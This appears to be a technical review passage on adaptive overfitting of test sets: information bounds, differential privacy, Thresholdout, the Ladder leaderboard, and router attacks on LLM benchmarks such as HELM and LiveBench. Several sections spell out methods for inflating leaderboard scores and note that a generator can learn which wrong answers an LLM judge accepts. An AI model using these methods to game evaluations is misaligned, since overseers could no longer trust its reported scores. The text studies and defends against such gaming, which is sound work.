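Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, had earlier proved a bound of this kind that depends only on information about the scores themselves. In their example, a researcher measures many biological markers and reports the average of the one that varies most. This choice depends heavily on the data. But if the measurements are normally distributed, a marker's sample average is independent of its sample variance, so the choice gives no information about the averages and the reported figure is unbiased.

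Their bound is close to exact when the generator takes the best of many candidates. For the best of 100 random answer lists on 1,000 cases, the bound is 4.8 points and the actual excess is about four. If one candidate is much better than the others, almost any sample would lead to the same choice, so the information and the bias both fall, even though the number of possible replies stays the same.

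Russo and Zou also show that the information revealed in successive rounds adds up, so a developer can limit the total in advance and stop when the rounds reach that limit. The mutual information is hard to measure, however, because it depends on the population and on the generator's behaviour, which are both usually unknown, whereas anyone who knows the format of the replies can calculate b.

The judge's procedure can sometimes guarantee a low figure. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) studies judges that compute each reply from a small random part of the sample. If the judge draws one case at random in each round and reports only whether the candidate passed it, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the feedback adds little to the ordinary sampling error for about n/2 rounds. The guarantee then weakens slowly and becomes worthless at about n²/2 rounds. Other work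 has tightened the bounds themselves. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019), for example, uses the information the final result contains about each case separately.

### Averages and rare failures

Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when an occasional run goes very badly. For example, a judge might reveal all 1,000 correct yes-or-no answers in one randomly chosen run out of a hundred and nothing in the others. On average it would reveal only ten bits, but in that one run the generator could score 100% without knowing anything about the subject.

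Xu and Raginsky also prove a bound that holds with high probability, but it divides the information by the failure probability β. For the 100 predictable replies above, with a tolerance of ten points and a β of 5%, this bound requires about 23,000 cases. The description-length bound requires only about 3,650 for any 100 one-bit replies, predictable or not. Description length, though cruder, is therefore often the better measure for a developer who needs a guarantee about a single run.

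Dwork and colleagues introduced *max-information* to control rare failures directly. It is the smallest number k for which no transcript can make any sample more than 2^k times as likely as it was beforehand. Any error is then at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the generator were independent of the sample. A max-information of ten bits multiplies the failure probability in Hoeffding's inequality by at most 1,024. An approximate version ignores events with a small total probability and adds that probability to the chance of failure.

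Max-information also adds up from round to round, and it can be bounded for both short replies and noisy ones. A transcript of b bits has an approximate max-information of at most b plus a small allowance for the ignored events. Replies that satisfy differential privacy, a standard for adding noise so that no single case has much effect on a reply, have low max-information even if they are very long. A developer can therefore mix short exact replies with long noisy ones and track their max-information as a single total. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) also shows how to convert a bound on mutual information into one on max-information, and uses this to improve Russo and Zou's correction for p-values.

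Russo and Zou object that max-information can rise as bias falls. When a generator picks the top scorer and one candidate is clearly the best, the bias is small and shrinks towards zero as that candidate's lead grows. Max-information, however, grows without limit because it depends on the rare samples in which another candidate wins. It is therefore useful for protecting against a worst-case generator, but poor for estimating how much an ordinary generator has overfitted.

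### Going over budget

When a developer exceeds the budget, the guarantee no longer holds, but the score may still be accurate. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses the value of one statistic to decide which of many unrelated statistics to report. The data fully determine the choice, and by their measure it uses as much information as any choice among that many statistics could. The reported value is still unbiased, because it is independent of the statistic that determined the choice. Similarly, a 100-token critique uses up the entire budget of a 1,000-case test sample, but if it contains only advice to cite primary sources and no information about which cases are in the sample, the advice may apply equally well to new cases.

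The bound also covers only sampling error. A developer with 540,000 test cases could allow ten critiques and still be 95% confident that the sample score is no more than ten points above the population score. But if the generator learns from the critiques which wrong answers the judge accepts, both scores rise together, and the bound still holds while target quality stays the same or falls. The generator can learn the same thing more slowly from one-bit replies, and restricting the amount of feedback based on sample size does not limit the resulting loss of quality.

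## Adding noise and withholding answers: the reusable holdout

The transcript-counting bound allows a developer with 1,000 test cases only a few dozen bits of feedback. A judge can give far more replies if it adds random noise to each one, because the replies then reveal very little to the generator about any particular case. Privacy researchers worked out how much noise is enough while looking for ways to publish statistics about a group of people without exposing any one of them. In an evaluation, the test cases take the place of the people.

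### Differential privacy

A judge is *differentially private* if replacing any one test case barely changes the probabilities of its replies. More exactly, for any two samples D and D′ that differ in a single case, and any set E of possible transcripts,

Pr( transcript from D is in E ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( transcript from D′ is in E ) + δ

In the strict version, δ is zero, so with ε = 0.05, changing one case can make any transcript at most 5.1% more likely. A small positive δ allows rare exceptions.

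An average of n scores between 0 and 1 moves by at most 1/n when one case changes, so a little noise is enough to hide the change. The noise usually comes from a *Laplace distribution*, which is symmetric around zero. Its density falls by a factor of e for every σ of distance from zero, where σ is the distribution's scale. If the judge adds this noise to the sample score, a shift of 1/n changes the probability of any reply by a factor of at most e^(1/(σn)), so ε is 1/(σn). With 10,000 cases and a scale of one percentage point, ε is 0.01.

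To see why this limits overfitting, suppose the generator's final candidate depends on the sample only through private replies, and that in a second run a fresh random case replaces one case in the sample. The original case has no influence on the second run, so the final candidate's expected score on the original case equals the expected population score. Because the replies are private, each possible candidate is at most e^ε times as likely in the first run as in the second, so the expected score on that case in the first run is at most e^ε times the expected population score. The same is true of every case in the sample, so with ε = 0.05 the final sample score is on average at most about five points too high. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, credit this observation to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

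Dwork and colleagues also prove a bound for single runs. If the replies taken together are differentially private with ε = τ, the probability that the final score is too high by τ or more is at most 3 exp(−nτ²). For a candidate fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2nτ²), so a developer who chooses a candidate using the private replies needs roughly twice as many cases to get the same bound.

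The argument holds however the generator works, because anything the generator computes from private replies, including its next candidate, is as private as the replies. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the generator and judge as one private algorithm. Older measures of an algorithm's stability lack this property, since an analysis of a stable result may be unstable.

Privacy also survives many adaptive rounds, although it weakens. The ε values of successive replies add up, even if each submission depends on earlier replies. For a small δ, a sharper result replaces the sum Tε with

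ε √( 2T ln(1/δ) ) + Tε(e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in a million, 100 replies at ε = 0.01 have a total ε of 0.54, whereas adding the individual values would give 1. The total for 10,000 replies at ε = 0.001 is also 0.54, whereas adding would give 10. Ten times as much noise per reply therefore allows a hundred times as many replies for the same total ε.

The vote among random answers shows the trade-off. With 100 lists and 1,000 cases, it gained ten points from scores whose standard deviation was 1.58 points. If the judge adds noise with a standard deviation of five points, the generator puts about 40% of the lists on the wrong side of one half, and its gain drops to about three points. In general, with T lists and n cases, noise of standard deviation s reduces the gain to roughly √T/(2πns). The remaining gain equals s when s is T^(1/4)/√(2πn), which here is about four points.

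The same fourth root appears in the general bound. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* gives an error of order T^(1/4)/√n for replies with well-chosen Gaussian noise, so a judge that adds noise can answer about n² queries.

### Thresholdout, line by line

Often the developer already has a decent estimate of a candidate's score from the training data and only needs to know whether to believe it. *Thresholdout*, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, spends privacy only when the answer is no. It uses a training set, which the generator may study freely, and a holdout set of n cases, which the generator never sees. The developer chooses a threshold θ, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and the procedure then runs as follows:

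1. Before the first round, it draws Laplace noise of scale 2σ and adds it to θ.
2. When a candidate arrives, it checks the budget. If B has reached zero, it gives no more replies.
3. Otherwise it computes the candidate's average score on both sets and adds fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ to the threshold for this round only.
4. If the two scores differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it replies with the training score and leaves B alone.
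5. If they differ by more, it replies with the holdout score plus Laplace noise of scale σ, lowers B by one and redraws the noise from step 1.

Here are three candidates with a threshold of five points, σ of half a point and a budget of two:

| Candidate | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Reply | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 72.5% | 1.5 | 5 + 0.6 − 1.1 = 4.5 | 74.0% | 2 |
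| 2 | 81.0% | 73.0% | 8.0 | 5 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 6.5 | 73.0 − 0.4 = 72.6% | 1 |
| 3 | 78.0% | 72.7% | 5.3 | 5 − 0.8 + 1.7 = 5.9 | 78.0% | 1 |

From the first reply, the generator learns only that its training score is about right. The second candidate has overfitted the training set, so the generator gets a corrected figure. The third candidate's gap is above five points, but the noise raised the threshold, so the reply is the training score, which is 5.3 points higher than the holdout score. A noisy threshold sometimes causes mistakes like this, but with an exact one, a generator could adjust a candidate until the reply switched and work out the holdout score from that.

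Replies that repeat the training score use almost no privacy. Changing one holdout case moves every gap by at most 1/n, and shifting the noise from step 1 by 1/n would offset that change in every round since the last failure. A thousand passes in a row therefore use no more privacy than one. Only failures add to the total privacy loss, and the whole run is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn).

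### What the guarantee costs

Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every reply is within τ of the candidate's population score, provided that fewer than B earlier candidates had training scores that differed from their population scores by more than τ/2. The required n grows with log T and, for large B, roughly with √B. The number of queries can therefore be exponential in n, as long as the number that overfit the training set stays somewhat below n².

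The constants are much less encouraging. The proof sets θ to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96 ln(4T/β)), and requires

n ≥ 2B / (σ · τ/8)

With a tolerance of ten points, 1,000 queries, a budget of ten failures and a failure probability of 5%, 4T/β is 80,000. Its logarithm is 11.29, so σ is 0.1/(96 × 11.29), or 0.0000923. The required holdout size is then 20/(0.0000923 × 0.0125), or about 17.3 million cases. An alternative formula, which grows with √B, gives 849 million cases and yields the smaller requirement only when the budget reaches around 30,000 failures.

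Two steps in the proof increase the number. The proof reserves only an eighth of the tolerance, 1.25 points, for the gap between holdout and population scores. It also requires every draw of noise to stay small across 1,000 rounds, so σ must be below a hundredth of a point, and noise that small can hide the effect of a single case only if the sample is enormous.

A developer could do better by never reusing a case. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 1,000 queries at this tolerance need 530 fresh cases each, or 530,000 in total. Thresholdout's requirement grows only with the logarithm of T, so it needs fewer cases than fresh sampling beyond about 32,000 queries, if the budget stays at ten.

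### The experiment on random data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout with far looser settings, on synthetic data modelled on Freedman's simulation. They generated 20,000 rows, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. The simulated analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size, or one standard deviation, in each. It then predicted the label by adding up the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation.

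With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be right just over 63% of the time on both sets, averaged over 100 runs, although no classifier can beat 50% on new data. The same arithmetic as for the vote explains the 63%. About one worthless attribute in twenty, or roughly 500 in all, passes both tests by luck. Their holdout correlations average 0.015 in the helpful direction, so their total averages 7.6, with a random spread of √500, or 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and spread is positive 63% of the time.

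When the analyst consulted the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to it, and its accuracy stayed close to 50%. The reported accuracy could still be up to four points off, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever it is within the threshold, here 0.04, of the holdout score. The noise level was 0.01, and the noise was Gaussian rather than Laplace because large errors are rarer with Gaussian noise.

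These settings are enough here because the analyst follows one fixed recipe, whereas the proof has to cover the worst possible generator. For a worthless attribute, the two correlations differ by more than 0.04 only about one time in 200. Nearly every reply therefore repeats the training value, and the analyst can no longer pick out attributes that looked good on the holdout by chance. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proven values to be applied directly.

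They also ran a version in which 20 attributes had a weak but real relationship to the label. A classifier using only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real pattern.

### Withholding without noise

SparseValidate, the procedure from the same paper that stops after a set number of failures, adds no noise. It lets the generator submit any yes-or-no question about the whole holdout set, including questions that no average can answer, such as whether a model refit on the holdout resembles the one fit on the training set. But the generator gets no corrected score when a check fails, and the number of failures allowed can grow only in proportion to n, not n².

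This is a very good trade for small budgets. Dwork and colleagues point out that SparseValidate could return a coarse number after each failure. Each failure then multiplies the number of possible transcripts by the number of values that could be returned. Suppose the judge repeats the training score when it is within five points of the holdout score, and otherwise gives the holdout score to the nearest ten points. For 1,000 queries, ten failures and a total error of ten points, counting transcripts shows that about 16,000 cases are needed, about a thousandth of what the Thresholdout proof requires.

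### Better bounds

Later proofs have narrowed the gap for noisy replies. Jung and colleagues imagine redrawing the test sample after the last reply from all the samples that could have produced the same transcript, each weighted by its probability given that transcript. This leaves the joint distribution of sample and transcript unchanged, so replies that are accurate on the real sample must also be accurate on the redrawn one. The replies must therefore be close to the average score over all samples consistent with the transcript, and privacy keeps that average close to the population score.

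Their formula for adding Gaussian noise to every reply requires about 270,000 cases for 1,000 queries at the same tolerance and confidence. That is half as many as fresh samples require, and the method needs no training set and has no limit on failures. The noise has a standard deviation of just under one point. Allouah and Duchi use a newer kind of noise that never exceeds a fixed size, which removes a logarithmic factor from the largest error.

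Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) introduced Guess and Check in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* because worst-case bounds are so pessimistic for ordinary analysts. Any procedure may propose a score and a margin of error, which a separate holdout set then checks. If the proposal passes, the analyst receives it unchanged. If it fails, the analyst gets a rounded holdout score, and later checks become stricter. As in SparseValidate, the guarantee comes from counting transcripts, so the holdout loses its usefulness mainly through wrong guesses.

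In tests, Guess and Check beat using fresh samples once there were about 2,000 cases, and it answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for Gaussian noise allowed. Thresholdout was a good source of guesses. In one run with 30,000 cases, only four of 40,000 checks failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. The test was mild, however, because only about 200 of the simulated analyst's 40,000 queries depended on earlier answers.

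The number of adaptive rounds can matter more than the number of queries. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* compared methods on an analysis with 400 simultaneous queries followed by one more based on the answers. Splitting the data worked best in that case, while Gaussian noise worked well when each of 400 queries depended on the ones before. The paper's software estimates the number of rounds from the analyst's code. A language model that reads every reply before its next attempt must be treated as adaptive in every round.

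### Self-improving agents in 2026

The most developed recent application withholds scores and adds no noise. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for agents that modify themselves. In each round the agent proposes up to K changes, REUSE compares each with the current system on one fixed evaluation set, and the agent learns only which change, if any, it has adopted. In round t, after p earlier adoptions, each comparison may use this share of the total failure probability β:

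β / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an adoption, so the denominator covers every history the agent could have seen. With K = 8 and β = 5%, the share is 0.16% in the first round and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in round 100 after three adoptions. If two systems differ on 10% of cases, REUSE can then reliably detect only improvements of at least about six points on 2,000 cases, or 2.7 points on 10,000.

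Sun and colleagues tested this on a program that classifies forest cover, which a small language model revised over 200 rounds. They repeated the run 30 times and checked every adoption on 50,000 separate cases. With 2,000 evaluation cases, always adopting the best-scoring change led to about 390 adoptions, of which 75 were false, meaning they brought no real improvement, while REUSE led to about 96 adoptions, none of them false. The final systems still improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false adoptions did little lasting damage.

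A rule that split the failure probability evenly over all possible comparisons also made no false adoptions, even though it ignores adaptive dependence. It gained only 2.35 points, probably because it is much stricter than REUSE in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a careful rule need not slow progress than that adaptive dependence caused the errors.

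*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) compared ways of releasing scores to an attacker that could make 8,000 queries about 200 audit cases. Exact scores let the attacker inflate its result by 3.24 units, about twice the study's limit of 1.64 for a valid audit. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample kept the inflation to 1.37, and both rounding and the Ladder reduced it to zero. Rounding stopped this particular attack, but the vote among random answers easily gets past it.

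*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring a fresh audit sample for every candidate, collected only after the candidate is final. This guarantee is the simplest to verify, and it may well be the best where new cases are easy to collect.

### Using it with an LLM judge

To use Thresholdout with an LLM judge, a developer would randomly divide a pool of tasks into two sets and have the same judge grade both with the same rubric. The generator must be able to attempt any task, as a prompt, an agent or a model can, because a finished document can't be scored on other tasks. The generator may be given everything from the training tasks, including its outputs, the individual grades and the judge's explanations. For the holdout tasks, a separate program collects the grades, computes the average and applies the threshold and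 the noise. The generator receives only one number per round from this program, with no information about which holdout tasks it failed.

The guarantee holds for any source of the trusted estimate, so a cheaper judge could supply it instead of the training set if that judge usually agrees with the main one. Developers who worry only about inflated scores can use a one-sided version, which uses the budget only when the training score is too high.

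Grading is a large part of the cost. Each query runs the candidate on the whole holdout set, so 1,000 queries on 16,000 tasks require 16 million gradings. The comparison also cannot detect judge error, because a style that the judge overrates scores well on both sets and uses none of the budget.

Written critiques of holdout outputs do not fit the scheme. Noise can hide one case in an average because one case moves the average by at most 1/n, but a single case can change a critique completely, and there is no obvious way to add Laplace noise to a paragraph. A critique that quotes a task also reveals that the task is in the sample. A developer who wants more detail than a total score could ask for the noisy failure rate on each rubric criterion, which is also an average, and count each rate as a query. Detailed criticism is best confined to the training tasks, where it reveals nothing about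 the holdout.

LLM judges often give different scores to the same output on different runs, but this variation is no substitute for calibrated noise. Some of it averages out. If each grade varies by 20 points, the average over 10,000 tasks varies by only 0.2 points, while ε = 0.01 requires noise with a scale of one point. On clear-cut tasks the judge may not vary at all, so its replies can reveal those cases exactly. Differential privacy needs a known amount of noise whatever the sample contains, and nobody knows the distribution of a judge's inconsistencies well enough to guarantee this. A generator could also resubmit the same candidate until the variation cancelled out. The developer therefore has to add the noise in ordinary code after averaging the grades, and count every repeated submission toward the privacy total.

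## Reporting only clear improvements, with one criterion or several

A developer who runs a search rarely needs an accurate score for every candidate. Most candidates are no better than the best one so far, and the developer only needs to know that they failed to beat it. The best score has to be accurate because it belongs to the version the developer will keep. Blum and Hardt designed their leaderboard, the Ladder, to keep only that score accurate. It needs no training set, adds no noise and can respond to any number of submissions.

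### A score that moves in steps

The Ladder stores the best score it has reported so far and scores each new candidate on the test sample. If the new score beats the stored score by more than a set step, η, the Ladder rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η, then reports and stores the rounded score. Otherwise, it reports the stored score again.

Suppose η is two points and the first candidate scores 71.3%. The Ladder reports 72%. The second candidate scores 73.1%, which does not beat 72% by two points, so the Ladder reports 72% again. This reply reveals only that the second candidate scored no more than 74%. The third candidate scores 74.6%, and the Ladder reports 74%.

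Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the *leaderboard error*, which is the largest gap in any round between the reported score and the highest population score among the candidates so far. They prove that after T rounds, whatever the generator does,

Pr( gap > α + η ) ≤ exp( −2α²n + (1/η + 2) log₂(4T/η) + 1 )

where α is the allowance for sampling error. The proof counts transcripts, and (1/η + 2) log₂(4T/η) is the number of bits it needs. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and every release raises the reported score by at least η, so there can be only about 1/η releases however long the search runs. A list of the rounds in which the score changed, with the new values, therefore describes the whole transcript.

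With a step of five points and 1,000 rounds, this comes to about 358 bits. The description-length bound then implies that about 50,000 cases are enough to keep the reported score within ten points of the true best with 95% confidence, allowing five points for the step and five for sampling error. A million rounds would take about 81,000 cases, which is only about 60% more data for a thousand times as many rounds.

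A smaller step η gives a finer score but allows more releases, and each release adds bits to the transcript. Ignoring logarithms, the sampling error scales as √(1/(ηn)), and the total error is smallest when this is about equal to η, at η ≈ 1/n^(1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a candidate fixed in advance.

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, showed that the separate check against the step is unnecessary if the leaderboard displays the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. He also found a shorter way to write down the transcript, so that 1,000 rounds at a total error of ten points need only about 17,500 cases. The display is then very coarse, because the step is also ten points and a candidate at 64% appears as 60%. For an error of one point, Zheng gives a million cases,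 but this leaves out constants and logarithms. With them, his theorem requires about 15 million cases for 1,000 rounds. He doubts that holding back so much data is worthwhile for most competitions, because the organisers could give it to the entrants for training.

### Why the hardness results do not apply

The Ladder can handle far more than n² submissions, despite the limits on adaptive queries proved by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman. Those limits assume a different standard of accuracy. The fingerprinting attacks used to prove them work only if most replies are close to the right answer to the query just asked, which forces the replies to depend on the sample.

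The Ladder estimates only the best score so far, which is easier than estimating every candidate's score. If the best candidate so far has a true score of 74% and the next one has 40%, the reply "74%" is correct, though useless as an estimate of the new candidate's score. Nearly all the queries in a fingerprinting attack would get a reply like this, which reveals almost nothing about the sample.

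The vote among random answers fails for a similar reason. Each time a random list sets a record, later lists have a harder record to beat, so only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists set one, even with no step. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder by letting only the record-setting lists vote. They calculated that the bias is then of order √(log T / n), about the same as the bias from picking the best of T candidates fixed in advance. In their simulated contest, the Ladder's error stayed within this range.

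Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can have an error below the order of √(log T / n). This limit holds even for candidates fixed in advance, so adaptivity can at most worsen the error from a square-root rate to a cube-root rate.

### The test on Kaggle submissions

Choosing the step η before a competition is difficult because nobody knows how close the entries will be. Blum and Hardt therefore made a version that computes the step from the data. It compares the new candidate with the previous best on each of the n cases, computes the standard deviation s of the differences, and releases the new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n. If the two candidates mostly succeed and fail on the same cases, s is small and a small improvement is enough. This is roughly a significance test at the 15% level, although Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because a candidate that depends on earlier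 feedback violates the test's assumptions.

Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The public leaderboard used 3,600 of the 12,000 test cases, and the final ranking used the other 8,400. Blum and Hardt replayed the 1,785 submissions they could process and recomputed both rankings. Within the top ten, the Ladder swapped the sixth and eighth places in the final ranking and rearranged the fifth, sixth and seventh places in the public one. These changes were too small to mean much. After correction for multiple tests, only the eighth- and ninth-ranked submissions had scores significantly different from the leader's.

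The replay shows that the Ladder would have done the contestants little harm. It couldn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because the contest had hardly any overfitting. The public scores were, if anything, slightly worse than the final ones. The contestants had also seen Kaggle's ordinary scores, and they might have worked differently if they had seen fewer. Bertran and colleagues have since tested the effect of limited feedback on automated research agents, which did at least as well with one-bit Ladder feedback as with full scores.

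*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, 2016) extends the Ladder to performance measures that are not simple averages. It uses a Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the test cases at random, to judge whether an improvement is convincing. The method is intended for contests with very little data.

### Getting more releases out of a ladder

The Ladder's protection depends on the number of releases, so an attacker's best plan is to obtain more of them, and Zheng points out that the simplest way is to open more accounts. If each of M accounts has its own Ladder on the same test cases, the error is of order (M log T / n)^(1/3). If every submission comes from a new account, the Ladder is no different from an ordinary leaderboard. An automated search can have this problem without any intent to cheat. If 50 parallel runs each keep their own record and share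 what they learn, the bound on the error is about 3.7 times as large as for one run. Using a single record for all the runs avoids this increase.

Zheng also defeated the version of the Ladder that sets its own step. His attacker starts with a list of half yes and half no answers, then swaps one yes and one no in each submission. If a swap corrects both answers, the score rises by 2/n. The required improvement is only 1.4/n, because just two cases differ from the previous best, so the Ladder releases the new score. Changing one answer at a time wouldn't work, because the required improvement would then be 1/n, and a correct change would only equal it. The attacker can repeat the swaps until nearly every answer is right. Each improvement is so small that a fixed step would have blocked it.

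*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a subtler attack on the original Ladder. Suppose the generator already knows the answers to some easy cases. It first answers them wrongly on purpose, then corrects enough of them in each later submission to clear the next step. It answers the remaining cases at random. Every submission sets a record, so the Ladder keeps releasing scores, and the generator can subtract the easy cases' contribution to see how well each random list did. It then takes a vote among the lucky lists as before.

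Hardt's remedy, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the record and to each released score. The error falls to order 1/n^(2/5), again ignoring logarithms, so limiting it to one point takes on the order of 100,000 cases rather than a million. In simulations, noise about three times as large as the chance variation in a random list's score largely neutralised the vote. Hardt also proved that a leaderboard whose releases stay close to the sample scores can't improve on the cube-root rate. Any leaderboard with a smaller error than the Shaky Ladder's would also be a breakthrough on the general problem of answering adaptive queries.

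With a single score, this attack can get only about 1/η releases, because each one requires the score to improve by at least η and scores can't rise above 100%.

### More than one kind of best

Many evaluations have no single score, because a model may be strong at mathematics but weak at translation, or helpful but expensive, and users weigh these qualities differently. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens to the Ladder's guarantee when a benchmark has d criteria and users can choose any non-negative weights that add up to one. In each round, the generator submits a candidate, a user chooses a weighting, and the leaderboard reports only the best score so far under that weighting.

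They give an example with three candidates and two criteria, measured by error, so that lower is better:

| Candidate | Error on criterion A | Error on criterion B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Under equal weights, candidate 2 beats candidate 1 by ten points. Candidate 3 has a lower average than candidate 2, so a leaderboard for the average would report nothing about it. But candidate 3 is the best by 30 points for a user who cares only about criterion B. Each new candidate is therefore the best so far for some user, by at least ten points.

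For a margin γ, *frontier capacity* is the largest number of candidates that could arrive one after another, each beating all earlier ones by at least γ under some permitted weighting. With one criterion and a margin of ten points, the capacity is 11. If users may look at any one of d criteria but not combine them, it is 1 + 10d, or 101 for ten criteria. If they may combine criteria freely, it can grow exponentially with d, because there are so many ways to trade one criterion against another.

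This capacity determines how much data the leaderboard needs. Allouah and Duchi proved that, at a fixed tolerance and failure probability, the required sample grows with log T for any fixed number of criteria, d. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log T, the sample has to grow with √T, the same rate as for answering every adaptive query. Between these cases, the required sample grows exponentially with d. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by about 32.

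The proof builds on Hardt's trick of making every submission a record. The generator prepares a long sequence of profiles, which are sets of scores on the d criteria, and gives each profile a weighting under which it beats all the earlier ones. To ask a query, the generator submits a candidate with the next profile, except that the answer to the query shifts the score on every criterion slightly up or down. This candidate must be the best so far under its weighting, so an accurate leaderboard has to report its score. The generator then recovers the answer by subtracting the profile's weighted score, which it already knows. Each query uses one profile, so the sequence must be at least as long as the number of queries. The attack works even if the profiles and weightings are public before the first round.

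In a simulation with 2,000 test cases, Allouah and Duchi found that 36 criteria were enough for 4,096 such submissions. The resulting error was more than four times as large as with one fixed weighting.

### Naming only the winner

Allouah and Duchi show that withholding the scores and announcing only which candidate is best does not restore the logarithmic rate. The generator submits two candidates with the same fresh profile. One carries the unknown answer to a query, and the other carries a value the generator has chosen, such as 50%. The winner shows whether the unknown answer is above or below 50%. The generator then tries 25% or 75%, and so on. Five comparisons narrow the answer to a range of about three percentage points, plus a small allowance for the leaderboard's own error. Each comparison needs a new profile so that no earlier candidate can win, but there are plenty of profiles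 when the capacity is exponential in d.

Even with one criterion, exact rankings can reveal too much. Zheng describes an attacker with two accounts, A and B, on a leaderboard that shows only ranks. The attacker changes one answer at a time and submits from whichever account is behind. If that account overtakes the other, the change was right. The accounts keep overtaking each other until both have nearly every answer correct. To prevent this, the leaderboard has to treat accounts with nearly equal scores as tied.

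### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks: two versions of HELM, a suite of standard tests from Stanford; LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions; and the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Each candidate was a *router*, a program that sends each prompt to one of two existing models. A random rule decided which model answered which prompt, so no router had any real skill at choosing between them. Testing a router takes little compute because the benchmark already holds both models' scores on every prompt.

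The attack had four steps:

1. On a separate set of cases, Allouah and Duchi chose two good models that made different mistakes.
2. They submitted thousands of random routers, all fixed before the attacker saw any feedback.
3. From the feedback, the attacker selected the routers that appeared to have done well.
4. The final router sent each prompt to the model that most of the selected routers had chosen.

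The study compared two kinds of feedback. Under the single-score rule, the attacker learned a router's average score only if it set a new record. Under the multi-criteria rule, the attacker learned a router's score on every task unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. Routers that pass this test form what economists call the *Pareto frontier*. Both rules reveal less than most public leaderboards, which show every score.

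Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials on each benchmark, each with a new split of the cases into a reused part and a held-out part that the attacker never consulted. They called the final router a false winner if it ranked first among the real models on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones. The table also gives the 90th percentile, over the trials, of the gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out cases.

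| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused cases | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score | Gap, multi-criteria | Gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
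| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

(The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others.)

On HELM Capabilities, the router was made from Grok 4 and o3, which ranked seventh and third on the full benchmark. The multi-criteria attack gave the final router an average rank of 1.3 on the reused cases, but its average on the held-out cases was 5.7, between the ranks of those two models. The final router did not rank first on the held-out cases in any trial on any benchmark.

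The reason for the difference is clearest on HELM Lite. The single-score rule revealed only two random routers across all 250 trials, because a random mixture of the third- and fourth-ranked models almost never beat the leader's average. The multi-criteria rule revealed about 13,000 routers per trial, because with ten tasks, a router that was lucky on a few was usually better than every earlier submission in at least one respect.

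The single-score results, especially on LiveBench, are less reassuring than the Ladder's theory would suggest. But the rule used on LiveBench reported every new best score, however small the improvement, whereas the Ladder reports only clear improvements. LiveBench also had only 204 reused cases, and one of the two models already ranked first, so the final router probably needed very little luck to win.

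These deliberate attacks use tens of thousands of submissions and a pair of models chosen to suit the method. Allouah and Duchi say they demonstrate a vulnerability and leave open how often it arises in ordinary model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check the gains on fresh cases. Still, the results weaken one reason for optimism, Blum and Hardt's idea that overfitting is often mild because ordinary developers in effect follow the Ladder's rule. That explanation fits a benchmark with one headline score much better than a benchmark on which every developer can be the best by some criterion.

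### Larger margins and the Frontier Ladder

An obvious repair is to require a larger improvement. Allouah and Duchi repeated the attacks with a rule that reveals a candidate only if it beats all earlier ones by more than a margin γ under some weighting of the criteria. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell from 93.2% to 66.8% under multi-criteria feedback, and from 56.0% to 8.4% under a single score. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also hid real improvements, so on three of the four benchmarks, the error of the published scores under multi-criteria feedback eventually rose again as the margin grew.

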